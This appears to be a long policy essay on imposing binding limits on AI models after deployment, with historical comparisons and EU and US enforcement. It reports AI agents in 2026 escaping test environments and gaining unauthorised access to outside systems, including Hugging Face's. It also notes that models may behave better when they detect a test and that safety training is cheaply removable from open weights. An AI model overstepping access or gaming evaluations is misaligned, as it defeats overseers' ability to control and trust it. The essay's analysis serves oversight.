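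Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, which limited what users lost. A company whose software relied on Fable could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 if it had prepared for that. Fable also came back more restricted, with some routine coding and debugging tasks now going to Opus 4.8 instead, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July and then had to pay for it separately (Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

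The episode shows that a company can switch off, in an evening, a hosted model that by its own account hundreds of millions of people can use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Whether the government's powers now amount to a licensing system is a separate question. The order worked because one company, subject to American law, controlled all the access. Had Anthropic published Fable's parameters, the same order would have stopped little beyond new downloads from the company's own site.

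### Copies that nobody can recall

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the average lag at about three months. Some capable open-weight models are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in November about running a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop.

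The lag between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first one that anybody can download is roughly the time people have to prepare. Users can shorten it by using more computing power on each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a small Qwen model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini using a technique that combines many attempts at a problem. Most of them work for Google DeepMind, which sells closed models, but the example comes from other researchers.

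Safety training gives little protection once the parameters are public. In 2023 researchers removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The models could still use such texts if somebody included them in a prompt. Developers also have to do the filtering before release, so it does not help with models already in circulation.

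The remaining option after release is to make copies harder to find and run. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other people had copies and put them back online. Removal would have worked better if Hugging Face had also blocked those copies, which it can recognise by their digital fingerprints until someone alters the file. Even then, people who searched harder could still find a copy.

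That may be enough for some purposes. A teenager in distress is unlikely to download a model of many gigabytes and set it up at home. She is more likely to use a companion app that runs an open-weight model on rented computers. Regulators can reach the app's maker, the company that rents out the computers and the app store, and any of the three can insist on a safeguard. Goemans and colleagues recommend such controls on cloud companies and on the systems built around a model. In the worked example, the 5 per cent of uses that never get a fix should therefore include only those on private machines. Many other uses of open-weight models belong with the hosted or embedded ones.

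Against determined users, the limit has to be outside the model, like the morphine pump's mechanical maximum or a bank's spending cap. Some harms can't be blocked by an outside limit, and the only defence left is to assume that attackers have the model and make the target harder to hurt. Software companies do this when they use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals can exploit them. This takes a lot of work, because defenders have to repair every important flaw and an attacker needs only one.

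### The case for openness

There are good arguments for publishing model parameters, and the order of 12 June added another. A foreign hospital that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been affected by the order. It could also keep patients' records on its own computers and go on using the exact version it had tested for as long as it liked. The provider of a hosted model can change it overnight, which can invalidate the hospital's trials.

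Openness also helps people find faults. Outside researchers can examine a published model's inner workings and repeat each other's experiments, whereas OpenAI's figures on suicidal users rest on conversations that nobody else can check. Open models also make it less likely that everyone will depend on two or three companies. Goemans and colleagues warn that if one model becomes dominant, its subtle flaws will be everywhere.

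These benefits are large for most models, but publication is the one form of release that nobody can reverse. By Collingridge's standard, it is therefore acceptable only if the worst mistake is small enough to live with. That is usually true of a model that summarises medical records, but not of one that could help someone attack a hospital's computers. A developer can get most of the benefit at less risk by hosting a new model first and publishing it some months later, after thousands of users have shown what goes wrong. Researchers and hospitals have to wait longer, and the approach works only if rivals delay too, which is doubtful while companies and governments compete for influence by giving models away.

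### When a user cannot do without it

Even where a provider can switch a model off, the people who rely on it may make that very hard. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, with GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, before Raine's parents had sued the company, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so suddenly withdrawing a model may distress people who are already vulnerable.

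When an organisation loses an AI system, the first problem is the work that stops. Suppose a hospital reads 400 scans a day with AI support and its radiologists can read only 250 without it. After a 19-day outage, as long as Fable's, 2,850 scans are waiting. If 1 per cent of them show something urgent, 28 or 29 patients who need a diagnosis now are still waiting, unless somebody sorts the queue well. Switching the system off could then kill more people than the fault that prompted it. A regulator who knows this will hesitate, as the FDA did over the Therac-25.

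Other problems continue after a system is withdrawn. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, points out that organisations are left with records full of the system's old judgements, besides lost skills and altered procedures. A risk score that a withdrawn program wrote into a patient's file can still influence her doctor years later. Frimpong concedes that evidence is scarce. Amazon abandoned a recruiting program that marked down women's applications, but nobody has published an account of how it affected the company's hiring afterwards.

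From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a program that flagged claims for childcare benefit as possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of which had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth services took more than 1,600 children from affected homes. Switching off the program reversed none of this, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong therefore proposes that organisations keep a record of every decision a system influenced, so that they can find the people it harmed, and that they name somebody who remains responsible after the shutdown.

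Organisations can reduce the disruption from a shutdown if they prepare while the system still works. A hospital could keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, and have its radiologists read scans without AI one day a month. The hospital would be slower on those days, but it would learn how long it can cope, and its staff would keep some of their skill. Few managers will choose to do this, because it helps only in an emergency that may never happen. A regulator could require a test of working without AI before a hospital puts the system into routine use, while it still employs people who can do the work without it.

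## Have other technologies been brought under binding limits after wide adoption?

Regulators have often limited products that people already depended on. For example, they tightened trading halts after computers had taken over share dealing. Such late control can work, though Collingridge's dilemma implies that it will be slow and expensive. The United States forced drug makers to prove that their products worked, set safety standards for cars, and fitted locks to nuclear weapons it had already deployed. A treaty on landmines achieved a great deal before several members left it, while an American law on industrial chemicals mostly failed.

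### Medicines that nobody had shown to work

From 1938 an American company had to show the FDA that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The new law also applied to medicines approved since 1938. About 4,000 of them were still on sale, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

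In June 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge the evidence of effectiveness, which the companies had to supply. Thirty panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and finished in June 1969. They found only 12 per cent of the medicines effective for every use on the label. A medicine outside that 12 per cent could still work for some illnesses, and its maker could keep selling it by dropping the unproven claims.

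Getting the useless products off the market took much longer. Upjohn, a drug company, went to court to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, and lost its appeal in 1970. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the FDA could withdraw a medicine without a hearing if its maker had no proper trials to offer. The FDA also applied each finding to every copy of the same medicine, so it did not have to argue about each brand. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, or 31 per cent, not effective, and 167 were still pending, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) describes an FDA list from August 2006, 44 years after the law, with 17 unfinished items. These figures are counts of products, and it is much harder to establish how many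 patients got better treatment as a result.

### Cars already on the road

In 1966 Americans owned more than 90 million motor vehicles, and about 51,000 people died on the roads. That September Congress told the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. The first standards applied to most cars built from January 1968 and required seat belts and steering columns that give way in a crash. Owners did not have to alter their old cars, so cars that didn't meet the standards stayed on the road until people scrapped them, which took ten years or more.

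Deaths per 100 million miles fell by 80 per cent, from 5.5 in 1966 to 1.09 in 2013, but the law was not the only cause. The rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1961, or nearly 4 per cent a year, without any federal standards. After 1966 it fell by about 3.4 per cent a year. Better roads and emergency care helped in both periods.

Comparing cars built just before and just after a safety feature was introduced gives a fairer test. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, relied largely on such comparisons when he estimated in 2015 that the main features had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. NHTSA had an interest in a high figure, and carmakers would have added some features without the standards. Even if the standards account for only a third of those lives, they saved about 200,000 people.

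Under NHTSA rules, most 1974 car models in America had an interlock that stopped them from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. The interlock was technically sound, but drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require it. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt. States began requiring people to wear belts in 1984, and by 2012 about 86 per cent did. A rule that made everyone prove their age before using a chatbot might also annoy enough voters to be repealed.

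### Locks on weapons already deployed

In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, were developing a lock that would keep a weapon from arming until somebody entered the right code. Bellovin (2004) writes that such locks guard against terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original worry was America's allies.

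The armed forces resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head them, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough. Their concern about readiness was reasonable, because a jammed lock or a late code could leave an army defenceless. According to doc.surf's *permissive action link*, the lock was first called a "proscribed action link", until military leaders realised that "proscribed" means forbidden.

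In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued on 6 June, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons already sent or still to be sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. Weapons elsewhere got locks later. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had none, and the Navy's submarine missiles got a comparable device only in the 1990s. Our American Stories' *For Nearly 20 Years the U.S. Nuclear Launch Code Was 00000000* repeats a claim that the Air Force set the codes for its missile silos to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If the claim is true, the locks were no safeguard, much as a doctor's signature is no safeguard after a one-second review.

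The effect of the locks is hard to measure, because nobody has fired a nuclear weapon without authority, either before 1962 or since. The case is better evidence that a government can add a lock to a deadly weapon after deploying it, against the wishes of the people who use it. It helped that one man could order the locks installed, and that they did not stop the army from using the weapons when he told it to. An army could put a similar lock on the mode in which a drone chooses its own targets.

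### The landmine treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, so nobody decides to attack that particular person. Armies had used such mines for decades before governments adopted a treaty banning them in September 1997. The treaty does not cover mines that a watching soldier detonates. Members must stop making and using the banned mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten.

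More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 12 that still make them or have not promised to stop, and four of them appear to be making mines now. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Clearing mines from the ground has gone less well. Of the 32 members with current clearance deadlines, 26 have been clearing mines for 20 years or more.

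Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell 62 per cent, from 8,807 in 1999 (Article 36, *Fifteen years after the landmine ban the number of new casualties halves*) to 3,308 in 2013 (Landmine Monitor, 2014). The true fall was probably larger because recording had improved. Article 36 also cites an estimate of 26,000 casualties a year before the ban, but this includes unrecorded cases, so comparing it with 3,308 would exaggerate the treaty's success. Some of the fall came from the end of wars, such as Angola's in 2002.

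Much of that gain has since disappeared. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, more than twice the number in 2013. Half were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. Improvised mines, which can be made without an arms factory, caused a third of all casualties in 2024, more than factory-made anti-personnel mines.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) explains that each had only to give six months' notice. A country at war cannot withdraw, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, but the other members rejected the suspension. Lebanon has since joined, and *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (MAG, 2026) puts the membership at 162, down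 from 166.

These departures cannot explain the casualties of 2025, because the first took effect only in the last days of that year. They may cause casualties later, since Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. The treaty held in Europe for a quarter of a century while its members felt safe. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same exit clause could also lose members when they were most likely to use the weapons.

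### Chemicals that nobody had to test

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to restrict industrial chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but about 62,000 substances already in use could stay on the market without review. The EPA usually had to show that one of these substances might be dangerous before it could order tests, which is hard to do without tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of them and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals in almost three decades.

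Asbestos, a mineral fibre used in insulation and brakes, was hard to ban even though doctors had known for decades that it caused fatal lung disease. The EPA worked on a ban for ten years and issued it in 1989. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban because the EPA had not shown that it was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. Congress removed that test in 2016 and set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals.

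In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to comply. In 2025, under President Trump, the agency announced that it would reconsider the ban but dropped the plan three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of the challengers, including the chemical industry and a trade union, had standing, meaning that none had proved an injury that entitled them to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first on asbestos under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal.

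The ban therefore survived without any ruling on whether it was justified. At the hearing in June, a government lawyer had warned that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was "unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical", according to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that wanted a stricter rule. Her worry was reasonable, and the reformed law may not be much easier to use than the old one. In September the same court threw out an EPA rule that had banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

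Americans had almost stopped using asbestos long before the ban. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because sick workers sued the manufacturers and other materials were available. Olin, one of the last companies to use asbestos, dropped its own lawsuit against the ban in May 2026 and has been working on ways to make chlorine without it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. But the ban does not cover the asbestos already in homes and schools, and the diseases appear decades after exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, killed 2,597 Americans in 2015, slightly more than in 1999.

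### Five features compared

Five features help explain these results. A limit is easier to impose if a product has few producers, users replace it quickly, a substitute is available, its harm is easy to measure, and inspectors have the power to remove it. The table scores each feature 2 if it makes a limit easier to impose, 1 if its effect is mixed, and 0 if it makes a limit harder to impose. The scores are rough judgements.

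| | Few producers | Quick replacement | Substitute | Measurable harm | Inspector who can remove it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Cars | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Nuclear weapons without locks | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Industrial chemicals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hosted AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
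| Open-weight AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Hosted AI resembles the technologies that were successfully limited, because a few companies run the leading models and can replace them quickly, and customers who have prepared can switch to another. The harm is harder to measure than road deaths, because the provider holds the conversations and a suicide has many causes. Hosted AI scores only 1 for having an inspector, because the American government had to use export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to force the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

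Open-weight AI has the lowest score. Anyone with a copy can alter it and pass it on, copies never wear out, and inspectors can't reach private computers. A hosted model is a good substitute for most users, but not for someone who wants a model without safeguards.

Autonomous weapons score about as badly as mines and chemicals, except that they are replaced sooner. A mine can kill for decades after a war ends, but most attack drones fly only once, so a government that changed its rules on new drones could change most of its drone arsenal within months. Limits are still hard to enforce because several countries make the drones from cheap parts, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a machine or a person chose the target.

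The totals are only a rough guide. Landmines score lower than chemicals, yet the landmine treaty achieved far more than the 1976 chemicals law. Anyone scoring past cases also knows how they ended, which makes the features seem to explain the outcomes better than they do.

The burden of proof, which is not among the five features, may matter more than any of them. In 1962 Congress made drug companies prove that their existing products worked, and the FDA dealt with most of some 3,400 products in 18 years. When Congress turned to existing chemicals in 1976, it made the EPA prove that they were dangerous, and the agency restricted five in almost three decades. Both agencies faced thousands of existing products and companies willing to sue. Chemicals are harder to judge, but that alone can hardly explain the gap. A regulator that had to prove an AI model dangerous before it could demand the company's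 test results would face the same obstacle as the EPA.

Five cases are also a small sample, and other late limits had mixed results. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the polygraph, or lie detector, spread for decades although scientists doubted that it worked. American judges kept it out of most trials, but by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year. The essay presents this as unchecked growth but omits the 1988 federal law that stopped most private employers from using the machine. That law came more than sixty years after the polygraph was invented, and it does not bind government agencies, which still test their own staff.

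### Free copies and short lives

AI models differ most clearly from older products in that they can be copied. A partial ban on mines achieved a great deal, but one on a published AI model would achieve much less. If 40 of 50 equally large mine producers close their factories, the supply of new mines falls by 80 per cent. But if 40 of the 50 people who hold a copy of an AI model delete it, the other ten can still supply everyone who wants one. Even if each of the 50 had a 99 per cent chance of deleting it, and decided independently, the chance that no copy would survive would be only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. With 1,000 holders, it would be practically zero.

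Copying does not remove every physical limit, because somebody still has to pay for the computers that run a model or the explosives that a drone carries. The same is now true of landmines, since anyone can copy the design of a casing but not the explosive inside it. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, one Ukrainian group has collected money for parts to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers.

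Easy copying helps regulators when a model is hosted, because the provider can give every user a corrected version overnight. The car standards of 1968 took a decade or more to reach most cars on the road.

AI also changes much faster than any of the older products. The asbestos that the EPA banned in 2024 was the same mineral as in 1976, so evidence against it could accumulate for half a century. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months. The drug panels took only three years, but a review of GPT-4o that took as long, even if it had started at the model's release, would have finished more than a year after the model was removed.

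Car standards suggest a way round this, because they specify a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. Under one early standard, the steering column may not move more than five inches towards the driver in a test crash at 30 miles an hour. The same test applies to each year's new models. Regulators could set similar tests for AI, although a model may behave better when it detects a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars also contained software that could recognise an emissions test and make the exhaust cleaner during it. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

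A general AI model also has far more uses than a car. The EPA had to decide which of methylene chloride's 53 uses to ban, which to allow and under what conditions. Nobody could draw up such a list for ChatGPT, so it is more practical to write a test for a single task, such as renewing a prescription or stopping for a school bus, and apply it to whatever model does the task that year.

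## Who can check the limits and order a stop?

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University ran road tests that helped to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. They could publish their findings, but they couldn't take the cars off sale. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to refuse approval for its 2016 models.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the ability to check an AI system and the authority to stop it are also split among different institutions. Companies know most about their systems and can switch many of them off, but they lose money by doing so. Governments can order a stop but often learn of a fault late. Universities are good at finding faults but have little authority outside their own laboratories and hospitals.

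### What the European Commission can demand

Part of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including those to public health and safety, and report serious incidents. A code of practice that most of them have signed gives them ten days to report a death.

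The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

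A full fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. If a company puts the chance of that fine at one in four, the expected cost is less than three days' sales, and keeping a popular model on the market for another month could be worth much more. Bad publicity and the prospect of further fines discourage defiance, but the process is slow. The Commission must give the company a hearing before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) takes the EU's law on online platforms as the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

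The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". Talks suit cooperative companies and an office with few staff. The unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030. Hiring them will be hard, because people who can evaluate an advanced model can usually earn far more by helping to build one.

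### The first investigations

The AI Office's first serious test concerns the AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

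The AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). On a strict reading of Liu's standard, the EU had gone more than four months without a substantive response.

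The companies may have a good defence. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act does not apply to research and development before a model's release, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but neither company meant to run one. If the companies are right, the Commission could act against a model that broke into a hospital's computers only if the model had already been released.

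### High-risk uses and the military exemption

For most fatal decisions, the EU AI Act's rules on particular uses matter more than its rules on general-purpose models. Its high-risk category includes software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, and AI in many medical devices. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

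The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had named their enforcement contact point to the Commission. Duties that nobody was ready to enforce would have achieved little, so there was a fair case for waiting. But a system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Each month of delay therefore exempts more products, much as the American chemicals law of 1976 spared existing substances from review. AI products change more often than chemicals do, so many should lose the exemption at their next redesign, unless their makers put off improvements to keep it.

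Cars and aircraft are largely outside these duties because they have their own European safety laws. Weapons are outside the Act entirely, because it excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever makes or operates them (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A commercial chatbot does not become exempt because an army also buys it, but a special version for the army probably does. National security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not, according to an essay on Verfassungsblog. A government could exploit this by describing a police drone as a national security system. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, so only a national parliament, a court or the army itself can stop an unsafe weapon, and the EU cannot.

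### Voluntary rules in Washington

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

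That description fits the leading companies, which can no longer assume they may release a model without the government's consent. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and deadlines, and a company that is refused can appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and the export control law of 2018 rules out most ordinary court challenges. The government has therefore shown that it can stop a model without disclosing what would lead it to do so. Export controls are also the wrong tool for most fatal decisions because they restrict foreigners' access to technology, so they would not protect an American patient from a model that recommends the wrong dose.

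The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before it is settled what the auditors should check. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can also leave it. If a company publicly promised an audit and never held one, the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against it for deception, but would not have to.

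State law goes further in some respects. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for such companies, and the state cannot block a release. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing one. Companies reasonably object to following up to fifty different sets of rules. A federal law with equivalent duties would solve that problem, but striking down the state laws without replacing them would leave only the voluntary promises.

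### When waiting costs lives

People can also die because strict rules keep useful systems from them. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers could, over several decades, save hundreds of thousands more American lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Regulators should take this argument seriously, but it depends on knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer, and it would take billions of miles of driving to show that for deaths.

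Suppose a new medical system would save s lives a month if it works, but has a probability q of a hidden fault that would cost h lives a month. A trial lasting t months would reveal the fault. Without a trial, doctors would need m months to notice the deaths and withdraw the system. Holding the trial first saves lives on average only if

qhm > (1 − q)st

Let q be 20 per cent, s 10 lives, h 20 lives and t six months. Waiting for the trial then loses 48 lives on average, and releasing the system at once loses 4 for every month that the fault goes unnoticed. The trial is worth holding if the fault would take more than a year to notice. If hospitals reported deaths well enough for the regulator to withdraw the system within three months, immediate release would lose 12 lives, compared with 48 from waiting.

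These figures are invented, but they show why people who want faster approval have good reason to support compulsory incident reports and quick recalls. A regulator that cannot detect or stop a faulty system has to require more testing before sale. The calculation does not apply to a mistake that nobody can reverse or limit once it has happened, such as a nuclear launch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

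A company has the test results, the complaints and often the conversations, and it can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, but it loses customers to rivals if it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down, though none thought their company could do so alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Each company could still admit outside evaluators without waiting for the others.

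Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared the six to bank examiners. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with a bank supervisor's powers.

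| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each | Set by law |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Yes, independently | Findings mostly stay confidential |
| What the company can do about a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay | Challenge an order in court |
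| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | Can freeze a product or withdraw the licence |

METR has the stronger position at Anthropic, although Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has brought in more organisations, so they are less likely to all miss the same fault. But an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault the day before a release can only object and publish her findings later. A published warning can still help regulators, customers and courts, and executives who overrule one will find it harder to claim ignorance.

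Rosenbacke and colleagues want a contract that gives an independent supervisor the power to stop any action on a short, published list. The list would include releasing a model above a stated level of capability and letting agents operate outside a test environment. The companies would pay the supervisors through a common fund, so that no company could punish its supervisor by withholding money. The arrangement would need no new law at first. But a company could negotiate a list so narrow that it never applied, and would be reluctant to sign a stricter one before its rivals did. A supervisor could also wrongly hold back a useful medical model for six months, and somebody would have to answer for the delay.

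A supervisor may also fail to use its power. The Swiss bank regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. American aviation officials let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, which happened on 10 March 2019, and the United States followed two days later. The American delay would have mattered more if no other country could have ordered a stop. For the same reason, it helps that both the EU and the United States have some power over AI models, even if each sometimes uses it badly.

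Evaluators at an AI company are poorly placed to see most fatal decisions. They can test whether a model gives bad medical advice, but not whether an insurer's doctors read the files before following that advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals, insurers and other users record who acted on a system's output, who could have overruled it and what happened. Such a record would also help investigators after a death, if the organisation could not edit it.

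### Liability after the sale

Courts usually become involved only after somebody has been hurt. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for his dropped phone. It hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. A verdict that large gives carmakers a reason to look for similar faults, but it came more than six years after the crash.

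The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They make clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

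Suppose a program that a hospital installed in 2025 wrongly sends a patient home in 2027. The old rules from 1985 apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software sold by itself. If the maker had substantially changed the program through an update in early 2027, the new rules would apply, because the changed version would count as a new product. The new rules cover systems already in use only when their makers substantially change them. Under these rules, the maker is also responsible for defects that its own updates introduce and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The rules exempt free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, but not a company that builds such software into a product it sells.

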